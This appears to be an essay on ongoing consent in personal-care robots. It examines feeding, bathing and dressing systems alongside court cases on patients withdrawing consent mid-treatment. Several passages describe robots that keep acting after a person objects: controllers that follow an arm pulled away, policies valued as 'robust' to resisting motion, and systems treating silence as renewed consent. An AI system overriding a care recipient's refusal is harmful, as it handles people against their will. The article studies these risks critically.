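# Ongoing consent and mid-action correction in AI systems that provide personal care

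## Machines that give personal care, and why agreement at the start is not enough

Personal care is help with daily bodily tasks such as eating, washing, dressing, using the toilet and moving from bed to chair. Relatives and paid carers provide nearly all of it. Over the past few decades, engineers have built machines that do some of this work, such as robotic arms that bring a spoon to the mouth and programs that remind people with dementia to drink. The care recipient, the person the machine acts on or for, normally agrees before it starts.

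A person's agreement at the start may not last as long as the act does. Someone who agrees to be washed can, a minute later, be in pain, want a lighter touch or want the wash to stop. Ongoing consent is permission that has to hold throughout an act and can end at any moment. Human carers keep track of it partly without trying, by noticing a flinch or a stiffening shoulder. A machine detects such signs only if its designers gave it the means, and changes its behaviour only if they also decided how it should respond.

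English law provides a workable definition of personal care. *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014* include physical assistance with eating or drinking, toileting, washing, dressing, oral care, and the care of skin, hair and nails. They also include prompting under supervision, where a person could not decide to do these things without it. The drafters had human services in mind, but software belongs in this subject too, because a program that prompts a man with dementia to brush his teeth does part of a carer's job without touching him. *Physically Assistive Robots*, a review of 87 papers by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), draws a similar line between robots that help through physical interaction and "socially assistive" ones, which might keep someone company or coach them through exercises.

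### What is on sale, on trial and in the laboratory

The machines in care homes are mostly sensors. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports the results of an October 2025 survey of 8,955 establishments by Japan's Care Work Foundation. It found that 66.7% of residential homes used a bed sensor every day, and 9.1% a robotic aid for transferring people. The figure for talking robots was 1.0% across all types of service. Subsidies had favoured machines that lift or bathe people, with up to 1 million yen for each, compared with 300,000 for other devices.

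Among products that touch the person, table-top feeding arms have the longest history. My Spoon in Japan and Obi in the United States both reached the market years ago. Lifting machines range from prototypes to pilots. 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that RIBA-II, a Japanese prototype, lifted patients in a 2011 demonstration, and that Chinese nursing homes and community centres are now piloting transfer machines. The report's main subject, the Japanese-led AIREC robot, has so far moved a 15 kg mannequin from bed to wheelchair. A few facilities have brought in humanoids to help staff. APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release, dates one such experiment in Japan to July 2026.

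Trials in private homes involve less touching than the term "care robot" suggests. In the best-documented trial, a university laboratory runs a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the Durham, New Hampshire, apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian has a brain injury and dementia. The robot rolls out several times a day, prompts him to eat lunch or drink water, and shows exercise videos on its screen, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Its maker, Hello Robot, states on its *Stretch Assist* page that Stretch 4 is not yet for sale for individual use, and invites a small number of people to join a home pilot with its engineers and an occupational therapist. A Wuhan company plans to put 100 humanoid robots into households, but to do housework, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (June 2026).

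Bathing and dressing robots remain in the laboratory, and are fairly rare even there. Nanavati and colleagues list nineteen papers on eating, six on dressing and three on bathing or grooming, although many people need help with the last two. They found none on toileting, which may need special hardware that their search didn't cover. Only one of the nineteen papers on eating tested a whole system in the setting where people would use it.

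Newer work has begun to address bodies that move. *Manip4Care* (2025), which describes a robot that repositions a person's limbs, notes that earlier bed-bathing robots assumed a motionless limb and often needed someone to move it by hand. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports trials in which a robot arm pulled a sleeve onto seated volunteers while they moved.

### From sensing to motion

Most of these robots repeat a short cycle. Cameras, microphones or force sensors take measurements, a policy turns the measurements into a command, and the motors carry it out. The policy is a learned rule that determines the robot's next action from what it senses. Engineers obtain a policy by training a simulated robot with rewards or by recording demonstrations of the task. In *Dressing in Motion*, the demonstrations came from people who held still in various arm positions, and the policy then had to handle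 moving arms.

A machine can also work without sensing, replaying a fixed motion regardless of what happens, as a washing machine runs its programme. This is open-loop control. A machine under closed-loop control adjusts its motion to what it senses. Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the same task in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*. They recorded three clinicians washing six volunteers while wearing gloves with 65 pressure pads each, then transferred one recorded back wash to a robot arm with a soft hand. The robot washed a mannequin at a twentieth of the human speed.

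When the robot replayed the motion open loop, it pressed much harder than the clinician had for most of the wash, hard enough to shake the mannequin, because the real mannequin did not quite match the computer's model of it. For the closed-loop version, the team put the same kind of glove on the robot's hand. The arm moved toward the body when the total pressure fell below the recorded value and backed off when the pressure rose above it. This brought the pressure much closer to the clinician's and nearly ended the shaking.

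Pressure feedback also created a new fault. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers, the pressure reading stayed low, and the controller kept driving the arm inward toward a target pressure it could not reach. The open-loop version never had this fault. The team had to add a time limit to stop it. Feedback can correct only for what it measures, so a controller that measures only pressure does not respond to a cry of pain.

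### Who gives the orders

A care robot can take commands from the care recipient, a carer in the room or an operator elsewhere. *Is Silicon Valley Ready to Put Robots in Peoples Homes* (2026) describes how Keith Platt, an investor with quadriplegia who sits on Hello Robot's board, uses a voice-operated phone app to send his Stretch robot to a place in the house, then takes direct control to handle objects. Control from a distance is common in demonstrations, and Hello Robot's *Introducing Stretch 3®* labels the abilities it shows as teleoperated, meaning a person steers the robot throughout.

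Platt both starts the machine and lives with the result. In the Marquis home, those roles are partly separate. 林 (2026), in *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*, a Taiwanese article on the case, explains that the robot works from a written care routine on the wall, which includes a hygiene prompt for when Brian enters the bathroom. 林 adds that before using such a robot, families should decide what happens if the older person refuses. This is sensible advice, but people might skip it, because a schedule sets when the machine begins, and a daughter or a night nurse can fill one in without thinking about how the older person would stop it.

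Nanavati and colleagues report studies in which people wanted full control to stop the robot at any time, for instance with an emergency button they could reach or by letting go of a robot that was guiding them. A button suits someone who has decided to stop, but it is a poor way to ask for a lighter touch and is useless to someone who cannot press it.

### A robot washes a woman's arm

Suppose a robot is washing a woman's forearm, with her agreement. Partway through, she says "ow", but the cloth keeps moving. She says "not so hard", then pulls her arm away.

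Read most plainly, "ow" expresses discomfort, which may be pain, fear or unease. The person may or may not also want the act to end. The robot should ease off at once and find the cause, which could be the pressure, a sore patch of skin, or an elbow jammed against the bed rail. If the robot only stopped washing, the elbow could stay jammed.

When a woman tells the robot washing her arm "Not so hard," she is making a correction, which is a word, gesture or push meant to change how the act is done, not to end it. She is asking for a gentler wash, so the robot should continue with less pressure and keep it lower beyond the next stroke. If every correction ended the session, she would have to either accept being washed too hard or leave her arm unwashed.

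Pulling her arm away looks like a withdrawal of consent, so the robot should stop washing rather than continue with a lighter touch. It should move into a safe state, a position in which it can stop acting without putting her at risk. It should resume washing only if she agrees again.

Real signals are harder to tell apart. The same pull could be a sign of discomfort, such as a reflex because the cloth was cold. It could be a correction, with her turning her arm to offer the underside or shifting it out from under the pressure so that the wash can go on more comfortably. Or she could want the wash to stop. A camera could record much the same movement in every case.

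Her earlier reactions help to explain the pull. If she has already said "ow" and "not so hard" and nothing changed, it probably means that she wants the care to end. At the first touch, it is more likely a startle. A detector that classifies each half-second separately discards this evidence. It will also make both missed stops, where the machine continues although the person wanted it to end or pause, and false stops, where it ends or pauses when she did not want that. A false stop can leave her wet and cold, and repeated false stops will tempt a carer to switch the detector off, but a missed stop means that a machine is handling someone against her will.

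The pressure controller from the bathing study shows how current designs could do badly here for reasons that have little to do with recognising speech. If the woman pulls her arm away, the pressure drops, and the controller responds to low pressure by moving toward the body. The robot would follow her arm until its time limit ran out. Lakshmipathy and colleagues had watched their volunteers move a great deal under the clinicians' hands, but they tested the robot on a static mannequin, so their trials could not show this problem. They say frankly that the system is not ready for people.

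The dressing studies raise the same worry because they treat coping with movement as a merit. *Dressing in Motion* reports that its method tolerates human motion better than rival methods do. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) asked volunteers to rate whether the robot was "robust to my arm motion". This robustness is useful when someone scratches her nose halfway through a sleeve, but if she is trying to get out of the sleeve, it means the robot fails to stop when she wants it to. The volunteers also rated the force and their comfort, but only at the end of each trial, too late to affect what the robot did to their arm.

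### Why care is a hard case

Machines that give personal care need more than a stop button, partly because they work directly on bodies, and bodies vary. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) adopts pain-onset limits of 100 newtons for the forearm muscles and 60 newtons, roughly the weight of six kilograms, for the abdominal muscles. Fixed limits like these cannot account for a recent bruise. A physically harmless touch can also be unwelcome. For *PrioriTouch* (2025), 98 people rated how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body, and acceptance varied by region.

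Dependence can also keep people from objecting. Someone who dislikes a massage chair can get up, but a person who cannot wash alone may put up with a rough wash because the alternative is no wash, or because the same machine will be back tomorrow. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Someone else will not always be in the room to notice, either. 林 reports that Brenda Marquis can now go out shopping while the robot stays with Brian, which is a real gain for her but leaves him alone with it.

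Many care recipients also lack the means of protest assumed in the arm-washing example. Platt can move his head and neck and, to a limited degree, his shoulders. He could say "ow" but could not pull an arm away. Someone who has had a stroke may be able to pull away but not speak. Yet research relies heavily on people who can do both. Half of the papers in Nanavati and colleagues' review involved no participants with disabilities. The volunteers in the bathing study were able-bodied and aged 22 to 31, and the eight who tried bed bathing for *PrioriTouch* had no visible mobility limitations. Success with a healthy student who says "stop" and moves away shows little about how a robot would respond to someone who can only grimace.

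Finally, some actions are unsafe to stop partway. If a woman being moved from bed to wheelchair says "stop" and the machine freezes, she is left suspended between the two. A shirt stuck over the face is worse than a shirt on or off. Even when washing an arm, a robot that let go with both hands at the word "stop" would drop the arm if the person could not hold it up. In the bathing recordings that used both of the clinician's hands, most of the high pressure came from the hand that steadied the body, not the one that wiped.

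## What counts as withdrawing consent once care has begun

Consent makes it permissible to touch someone in a way that would otherwise wrong them. In *Yoder v. Cotton* (2008), the Supreme Court of Nebraska defined consent as "willingness in fact for conduct to occur", using the definition in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Touching someone without consent can be a battery, which is one such wrong. English law has a similar rule, which applies to everyday care as well as surgery. In its *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), the Department of Health told health staff to obtain valid consent before providing personal care, including help with dressing.

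In England, consent is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily, knows what the act involves and has capacity, meaning the legal ability to make that decision at that time. They do not have to sign anything; holding out an arm for a blood-pressure cuff is enough if they understand what the cuff is for. Consent lasts until the person withdraws it, although staff may need to ask again if the person's condition changes significantly.

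Consent also has a scope. A surgeon who operates on the wrong limb commits a battery even though the patient agreed to surgery. Within that scope, nobody has to ask before every touch. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) point out that a care robot seeking approval for each movement would be a burden. A woman who agrees to have her forearm washed has agreed to many strokes of the cloth, but not to having her chest washed.

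Courts have sometimes interpreted consent very broadly. In an older Nebraska case, a patient told her chiropractor not to work on her lower back and said that he adjusted it anyway. The judges held that her consent to chiropractic treatment defeated her claim of battery. This would be a bad rule for a robot, because when someone says "wash me, but leave my shoulder alone", the exception is part of what they agreed to.

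### Five forms of consent

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz took five forms of consent from American law and applied them to robots. One form, actual consent, means the person really is willing. She may say so, or others may infer it from what she does. In one of their examples, a restaurant host says "may I?", the guest extends his arms and the host takes his coat. The guest has agreed only to give up his coat, so the host would not have his consent to search him.

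Apparent consent covers honest and reasonable mistakes about whether someone is willing. For example, a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure with good reason to think the patient is willing, not knowing that the patient cannot bear to be touched. Presumed consent covers cases where the person acting knows that nobody has agreed but reasonably believes the other person would if asked, as when a passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car.

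Constructive consent is rarer and more controversial because it can override an explicit objection. For example, a police officer may keep a driver at the scene of an accident even if the driver demands to leave. The law treats the driver as consenting because a reasonable person would consent.

Reluctant consent is agreement that someone gives unwillingly. For example, a taxi driver takes a route through a part of town that his passenger associates with a past trauma, and she says nothing. The driver might have a legal defence, but Sarathy and colleagues argue that he should notice if she closes her eyes or looks away from the window, and should consider another route. Reluctant consent is probably the form that matters most in personal care, because many people depend too much on the help to refuse it.

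If a woman clearly tells a robot to stop washing her, most of these justifications no longer apply. Nobody can reasonably believe that she is still willing or would say yes if asked, since she has just said no. Only constructive consent would be left, and it is hard to see why a washing robot should be allowed to act against her refusal as a police officer sometimes can.

Some signals fall short of a refusal but still limit what the machine may do. Sarathy and colleagues separate cues that revoke consent from cues that withhold it for now ("not yet") and cues that make it conditional ("only if..."). Conditional consent does not hold if the other party fails to meet the condition, so a correction can affect consent. If a woman says "only if you do it more gently" and the robot carries on at the same pressure, it is washing her without permission, even though she never told it to stop.

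They also recommend that a change in consent should be able to suppress a robot's automatic behaviours. Without such an override, the pressure controller that Lakshmipathy and colleagues built would follow an arm that its owner had pulled away.

### A state of mind or a message

Lawyers who work on battery generally treat actual consent as a state of mind. Words and gestures are evidence of it, and under the Restatement a person need not communicate her willingness to anyone. In contract law, by contrast, consent depends on outward performance, as Sarathy and colleagues note. One could treat permission for care the same way, as beginning when a person communicates a yes and ending when she communicates a no.

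The two views disagree about a woman who stops wanting the wash but gives no sign of it. If consent is a state of mind, hers has ended and the robot is now washing her without it, though its makers may have an excuse. If consent is a message, hers continues until she signals otherwise. The views also disagree about a woman who says "stop" to see whether the robot obeys, but who would be content for the wash to go on. Her consent has ended if consent is a message, but not if it is a state of mind, because she is still willing.

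A machine can observe only behaviour, so on the state-of-mind view it always has to estimate whether the person is still willing. This gives designers a reason to have it look for signs of unwillingness and ask when it is unsure. The danger is that a designer might let the estimate override the person's words. A robot could predict from past washes that a woman will be glad of this one afterwards, and keep washing her while she tells it to stop.

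The message view rules that out. It is also easier to test, since an engineer can list the signals and check that the robot stops for each. But someone who cannot give a listed signal, because they freeze in fear or cannot reach the button, would count as consenting throughout.

Designers can avoid settling the dispute by requiring both that the person is willing and that she has not revoked the consent she expressed. The robot would then stop at a clear "stop" even if it estimated that she wanted to continue, and would check with her when she seemed unwilling even if she had said nothing. This would cause some unnecessary pauses.

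### *Mims v. Boland*

The leading American case on withdrawal during treatment, *Mims v. Boland* (1964), sets a much harder test for the patient. The Georgia Court of Appeals considered a woman's claim against her doctor and his laboratory technician over a barium examination in August 1959. Barium is given as a liquid that shows up on X-rays. The woman had a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties. She expected to drink the barium, as she had before, but the staff gave it as an enema through the colostomy.

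She testified that she asked Woolley, one of the defendants, to let her insert the tube herself. She was used to doing it and knew the passage had a bend. He refused. She said that she tried to take the tube out of his hand, but he would not let go and then shoved it in.

As the barium went in, she told him that she could not take all of it, because she had only a small part of her large colon left. He kept going. "That is just all I can take," she said. "It's just killing me." She begged Woolley and a doctor who was present not to give her any more. By her account she was shaking, and they had to hold her on the table.

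The judges found no earlier case, in Georgia or elsewhere, on whether a patient can withdraw consent after treatment has begun. They held that a patient can, but that this patient had not done so, because her testimony showed only "protestations" of pain and discomfort and disagreement with how the staff gave the enema.

The judges set two requirements for withdrawing consent. First, the patient's words or actions must come from "a clear and rational mind" and leave reasonable people in no doubt that she has withdrawn consent. Second, it must be medically feasible to stop at that point without harming her life or health. The patient has to prove both, and she can prove the second only with medical evidence. This patient had called no doctor to testify that the staff could have stopped safely, so she would have lost even if the judges had accepted that she withdrew consent.

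Her testimony contains all three of the messages that a care robot has to tell apart. "It's just killing me" expresses discomfort. Asking to insert the tube herself is a correction. Begging the staff not to give her any more sounds like a withdrawal, at least of her consent to more barium. A patient might beg for a pause while still wanting the examination finished, as people do at the dentist, and the Georgia Court of Appeals required her words to rule out even that reading. But that reading is strained, particularly since someone was holding her down.

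If withdrawing consent requires a clear and rational mind, then the more pain a patient is in, the easier it becomes to dismiss what she says about that pain.

The judges said they set the bar so high because a doctor who stops partway might cost the patient her life, and then face a malpractice suit or criminal charges. They added that a lower standard would expose the profession to "endless" harassment whenever treatment went less than perfectly. They were deciding only whether a doctor should pay damages for battery, not whether the staff had treated the woman well.

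### Later American rulings

In *Schreiber Ex Rel. Krueger v. Physicians Insurance Co. of Wisconsin* (1999), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more willing to accept a patient's change of mind. Janice Schreiber, who had delivered twice by caesarean, agreed to try a vaginal birth for her third child. At 8 a.m., during labour, she told her obstetrician, Dr Figge, that she had changed her mind and wanted a caesarean. He urged her to continue. After he broke her waters, she developed excruciating pain, unlike her contractions, and sent her husband to ask a nurse to pass on her request again.

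She asked for a caesarean once more at 1 p.m. Figge told her, in effect, that if he operated on every woman who wanted one, all births would be caesareans. She later testified that this intimidated her, so she did not ask again. When he returned at 2 p.m. and she said nothing about it, he took her silence as agreement. Her uterus ruptured, and her daughter Kimberly was born unable to speak or to move below the neck. Both sides accepted that Kimberly would have been healthy if delivered before 3:29 p.m.

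The judges found that Schreiber had withdrawn her consent although she never said the "magic words", "I revoke". They held that a patient can change her mind after a procedure starts, as long as there are viable alternatives. Withdrawing consent returns doctor and patient to a "blank slate", so the doctor must discuss the options with her again.

*Schreiber* does not directly reverse *Mims*. It concerned the duty to inform patients, not battery, and the judges never had to interpret an ambiguous cry because Figge admitted knowing that Schreiber would have preferred a caesarean. Still, the case shows why silence should not be taken as renewed consent. Schreiber had stopped objecting because objecting had not worked, and a robot that ignores someone's first few protests may produce the same silence.

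The Supreme Court of Nebraska ruled that Randy Yoder had consented to a medical examination by turning up and cooperating, and that saying he felt pain did not withdraw that consent. Yoder had to undergo the examination to pursue a work injury claim, and he told the doctor, Joel Cotton, that he had had shoulder surgery less than a month before. He claimed that Cotton manipulated the shoulder and injured it permanently, which Cotton denied. Yoder had taped the visit, and though much of the recording was unintelligible, nothing on it showed him asking Cotton to stop.

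This rule makes consent much easier to give than to take back. Yoder consented silently, by arriving at an examination he had to attend, but could withdraw his consent only with language that "unequivocally revoked" it. If a robot followed the same rule, most care recipients could start a wash by holding out an arm but could not stop it by pulling the arm away.

The *Mims* test is still in use. The Supreme Court of Guam adopted it in *Levin v. United States* (2016), after Steven Levin had eye surgery at a naval hospital. He said he withdrew his consent at least twice, once on seeing the equipment in the operating room and again after the anaesthetic. The judges used Nebraska's wording, which requires the patient's words to have "no other reasonable interpretation". This is slightly less strict than Georgia's version because it lets a court disregard far-fetched readings. The judges noted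 that Kentucky had also adopted the test, as had unpublished decisions in Connecticut and Tennessee.

Levin argued that doctors should have to prove that stopping was unsafe, instead of patients having to prove that it was safe. The Supreme Court of Guam disagreed and repeated the Georgia court's concern about harassment. It was answering a question of law from another court, so it did not decide whether Levin had withdrawn his consent.

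### Stopping to ask: Canada and England

Giovanna Ciarlariello had a bleed around her brain in December 1980. To find its source, doctors passed a thin tube through an artery from her groin and injected a dye that shows blood vessels on X-rays. During her second test of this kind, she began to moan and cry out, and her breathing quickened. When she had caught her breath, she told the doctors she had had enough and they must stop the test.

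They stopped. Ciarlariello's right hand was numb and she could not move it, but it recovered over several minutes, apart from some weakness. After about ten minutes, a doctor explained that one artery remained, which would take five minutes, and asked her whether they could continue. She said they could. The last injection caused an extremely rare reaction that left her almost completely paralysed.

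Ciarlariello sued, and her family continued the case after her death. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the final appeal on 22 April 1993, according to its *Case information* page. In *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination* (1993), the legal scholar Louise Bélanger-Hardy explains that the doctors won because Ciarlariello had agreed to continue. But the judges also said that when a patient indicates that she wants treatment to stop, the doctor must comply, unless medical evidence shows that stopping would threaten her life or cause immediate and serious health problems.

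The court did not have to decide how clear the signal must be, because everyone accepted that Ciarlariello had withdrawn her consent and that the doctors had respected this. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if they have the slightest doubt about whether a patient is trying to withdraw. She also reads the exception for danger narrowly, saying it should let a doctor close a wound or take out a catheter but not complete the procedure against the patient's will.

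Bélanger-Hardy has doubts about how the doctors restarted the procedure. Ciarlariello was lying on an examination table with a catheter in her groin and staff around her, ten minutes after a frightening episode. The doctors asked permission to continue, which is subtly different from offering her a real choice between continuing and ending. Bélanger-Hardy accepts that they did not coerce her, but would have preferred them to leave the room while Ciarlariello's daughter or a social worker helped her think it over. A robot that asks "Shall I carry on?" while still gripping someone's arm puts milder pressure of the same kind on that person.

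In paragraph 45 of its guide for England, the Department of Health states that a person with capacity can withdraw consent at any time, including during a procedure. If she objects, the practitioner should stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong and explain the consequences of not finishing. An apparent objection may be a cry of pain, in which case reassurance may allow the practitioner to continue with her consent. If stopping would genuinely put her life at risk, the practitioner may be entitled to continue until that risk has passed. Pain and panic can also reduce capacity, which may sometimes justify continuing in her best interests, but the Department warns against using this as an excuse to ignore distress.

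The Georgia judges and the English officials both recognised that a cry of pain may not be a withdrawal of consent. In Georgia, this meant that staff could carry on without being liable for battery. In England, it was a reason to stop and ask what the patient meant. Unlike the Georgia ruling, the English text describes good practice as of 2009 and does not determine when a doctor must pay damages. Good practice is still the more useful model for someone designing a robot, because the robot has to decide what to do next rather than judge a past act.

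### When clinicians hear "stop" and carry on

Rules of this kind assume that the carer will act on a refusal once it is clear, but research on childbirth suggests that this does not always happen. *Overlap between birth trauma and mistreatment* (Salter, Wint and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 28 nurses, midwives and doctors in one midwestern American city. One nurse described a clinician breaking a patient's waters: "She kept telling him to stop and he didn't stop." The family refused to let him back into the room.

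That is one account, and it comes from a colleague rather than the patient. The researchers recruited through flyers asking for clinicians interested in birth trauma, and through those clinicians' contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common such events are. But 18 of the 28 people interviewed described at least one event that fitted a standard list of forms of mistreatment, even though no question asked about mistreatment.

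*Shroud waving self-determination* (van der Waal and van Nistelrooij, 2024) cites a Dutch survey of about 13,000 people on their experience of birth. Among those who refused a vaginal examination, 40% said that staff overruled them. So did 40% of those who refused a cut to widen the vaginal opening and 60% of those who refused medication. These are patients' own reports, and the refusals may have come before the intervention began rather than partway through it.

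Van der Waal and van Nistelrooij interviewed 31 mothers, midwives, trainee midwives and doulas (who support women during labour). They chose people who were already critical of Dutch maternity care, so the interviews can show how refusals fail but not how often. The themes included saying "no" and "giving up resistance", which recalls Schreiber's silence at 2 p.m.

These figures do not carry over to washing or dressing, because childbirth puts a second life at stake and sometimes leaves very little time. But they show that recognising a refusal is only part of the problem. Figge understood what Schreiber wanted. A robot that detected every refusal could still carry on if its designers ranked finishing the task above stopping. A robot that learns from recorded demonstrations by human carers may also learn to press on through protests if some of those carers did.

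### Should a machine stop on weaker evidence than a court requires?

A robot should arguably stop on far weaker evidence of withdrawal than *Mims* requires. Courts set a high threshold to protect clinicians from liability, but a machine can usually pause with little harm or disruption.

The passages about harassment support the claim about liability. But the Georgia judges also worried that a doctor who stopped too readily might harm the patient, and that concern would apply to a robot as well. The feasibility requirement already deals with this concern. If stopping would have endangered the patient, the doctor wins however clearly she told him to stop. The demand for unmistakable words changes the outcome only when stopping would have been safe, so protecting the patient is a poor reason for it.

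Robot manufacturers may also fear lawsuits and want the same protection, but their position differs from that of the doctor in *Mims*, who could be sued for stopping as well as for continuing. When a pause is safe, a manufacturer reduces its legal risk by building a machine that pauses.

Pausing does little harm at many moments in personal care, but not at all of them. A robot washing a forearm can lift the cloth, keep supporting the arm and ask what is wrong. Even in the middle of Ciarlariello's test, with a catheter in her artery, the doctors could wait ten minutes. But repeated pauses can become a burden. Someone with chronic pain may wince at every stroke and still want to be clean, and a robot that stopped each time would force her to keep defending her decision. In the middle of a lift, even one pause may be dangerous. The threshold for pausing should therefore be higher when a pause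 would cause more harm or burden.

Even if both claims were true everywhere, the conclusion would go too far if "stop" meant ending the act. A woman who has asked for a wash has made a decision, and a machine that abandons the wash because she grimaced is overriding that decision based on a guess, much as Figge put his judgment above Schreiber's.

The argument is much stronger for pausing and then asking. A grimace, a gasp or a first tug of the arm is enough to justify pausing where it is safe. A clear "stop", or a second pull after the robot has asked, should end the act. After pausing to ask, the robot should start again only if the person receiving care agrees, and it should not count silence as agreement. People who cannot answer the question need other arrangements.

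Under this rule, a machine giving the barium enema would have paused when the patient reached for the tube, long before she was begging. Most careful nurses would have paused then too, and the Department of Health already expects them to, so the low threshold is not a special burden on machines. *Mims* sets a minimum for avoiding damages, and good carers have always done much more than it requires.

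The burden of proof should also change, so that the manufacturer has to show why stopping was unsafe. Levin lost when he argued that the doctor should have to show this, but the rule suits machines well. A person who has just had a bad experience with a bathing robot would struggle to prove that it could have stopped. The manufacturer can work out before anyone uses the robot which moments are dangerous to interrupt, and build it so that it can stop at any other time.

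## Ways of keeping consent current while care goes on

A robot that pauses when someone objects must still judge, from moment to moment, whether the person is willing to go on. It can ask again at each step. It can treat the first yes as standing permission and give the person an easy way to stop. Or it can read implicit cues, which are natural behaviours, such as chewing or turning away, that are not meant as commands. These designs differ in how the robot treats silence and how much work they leave to the care recipient.

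Most of the evidence comes from robots that feed people. A meal is a good test because it consists of dozens of small acts, and someone may want one spoonful but not the next.

### Asking again at each step

Many feeding robots check for consent by waiting for the person to open their mouth. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) used this method as a comparison for its own system. The robot holds the spoon away from the face and invites the person to open their mouth when ready. When the person faces a camera on the robot's arm and opens their mouth, the robot brings the spoon to them. The robot treats a lack of response as a refusal and keeps waiting.

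That is a safe default, but the person has to make a gesture for every mouthful. Some of the 15 people who tried it had to hold their mouths wide open for a long time before the camera detected it. Several disliked having to make the gesture in the middle of a conversation.

Even frequent questions leave periods when the person cannot withdraw consent. In one feeding system, once the camera detected an open mouth, the spoon completed its whole movement. One participant complained that, after signalling, "you couldn't really change your mind about the bite".

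A button that the person holds down keeps their consent current. While collecting training data, Padmanabha and colleagues had six people feed themselves this way. The spoon advanced only while they pressed the button, so they renewed their consent continuously and lost nothing by hesitating. But many people who need help with eating could not hold down a button through a meal.

### Standing permission with a way to stop

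Under standing permission, care continues unless the person objects. The robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) kept offering food until the bowl was empty, while the person used a touch screen. Its developers tested it with students and in the home of Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments.

If a feeding robot continues until it is stopped, the person has to do almost nothing while the meal goes well. To stop it when something goes wrong, they have to notice the problem, decide to act and reach the control before the spoon arrives. Someone who tires during the meal may find this hardest when they most want to stop.

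If a person gives standing permission but has no stop control, the system provides care on its own schedule, whether or not they are ready. In the WAFFLE study, the second comparison method brought a spoonful every 45 seconds regardless of what the person was doing. One participant said that when a bite came too soon, they still had to take it.

### Reading natural behaviour: WAFFLE

WAFFLE is meant to time bites without making people answer questions or press buttons. The person wears glasses with a motion sensor, which picks up chewing and head movements, and a microphone against the throat, which picks up swallowing and speech but not the sounds of the room. Twice a second, a small neural network uses the latest second of data to predict the time until the next bite. The spoon moves forward if the prediction is six seconds or less and stops if it is longer. Users can raise or lower this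 threshold to make the robot more or less assertive.

The network learned from 14 people without impairments. Six controlled the spoon with the button. The other eight believed that the robot was autonomous, while a researcher secretly worked the button according to written rules. When the person was eating alone, a glance towards the robot counted as "go" and took priority over leaning back or turning away, which counted as "stop". Someone who watched an unwelcome spoon while leaning away from it could therefore have taught the network to advance. For meals in company, the stop signals took priority.

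Every training example also counted down to an actual bite, so the network estimates when the next bite will happen, not whether the person wants one. It has no way to represent "I'm full".

The system's predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for a guess that ignored the sensors. Padmanabha and colleagues also compared its stop and go decisions with how the six people had used their own button. The decisions matched 67% of the time, or 70% with the best threshold for each person. A robot that always advanced would have matched 40% of the time. People accept a range of timings, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, but these figures are too low for the sensors to be someone's only means of refusing.

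The main trial had more encouraging results. Fifteen people without motor impairments sat in a wheelchair, with straps restricting their movement, and tried all three methods alone and while talking to a researcher.

| Participants out of 15 who... | WAFFLE | Open mouth | Every 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| found the timing appropriate when alone | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| called it the "right time" when alone | 13 | 9 | 0 |
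| found the timing appropriate in company | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| called it the "right time" in company | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Participants felt more in control with WAFFLE than with the timer, and about as much in control as with the open-mouth signal. Around other people, they found WAFFLE less distracting and less work than the open-mouth signal. Thirteen of the 15 ranked it first overall.

Two people with motor impairments then used WAFFLE at home with a different robot arm. Both liked WAFFLE, though they chose opposite ends of the assertiveness scale. The woman, who has multiple sclerosis, preferred it to her human carers, some of whom watch television instead of watching her chew. She also recalled that the robot once didn't respond when she moved her head, though she thought the movement might have been too slight. Neither participant tried the other two methods in this study, and each ate only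 six bites per session.

### Where the cues went wrong

In the main trial, some people opened their mouths in anticipation as the spoon approached, and this movement caused a false stop even though it showed they were ready. For the home trial, Padmanabha and colleagues programmed the robot to finish its approach once the spoon was within five centimetres of the mouth. This is a reasonable fix, but WAFFLE no longer stops the spoon if the person turns away at the last moment. The home robot had other safety features, and anyone using such a system needs a safety feature that works over those five centimetres.

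Other participants had the opposite problem. One said the sensors sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing. Another, who speaks slowly and pauses to think, felt the robot was "smothering me with food". A third had to sit unnaturally still to get any food.

WAFFLE treats sitting still and quiet as consent, though a person who has frozen in fear may look much like one who is ready to eat. One participant observed that the method in effect assumes the person wants to be fed continuously and looks for suitable moments. It therefore works as standing permission with automatic pauses.

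Pauses also end automatically, which is fine when someone has been chewing. But if a woman turns her head away to refuse and then sits still, the spoon may come towards her again. The robot would be treating her silence as renewed consent, as Figge did with Schreiber's. Another participant had to find ways to keep unwanted food away, such as pretending to chew.

The participant who felt smothered suggested a better arrangement, in which opening the mouth starts the spoon and the wearable sensors can slow or stop it on the way. Implicit cues are well suited to pausing, since a mistaken pause usually causes a delay of a few seconds, but much less suited to starting or to resuming after a possible refusal.

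### Feeling in control and being in control

CRAFTT, a feeding system from Imperial College London, uses a camera to track small facial expressions, head movements and gaze. It treats differences from the person's own baseline as signs of comfort or stress, so it depends on how accurately discomfort can be detected from a face on camera. It then adjusts how fast the spoon approaches and how far from the mouth it stops, balancing comfort against efficiency and physical effort.

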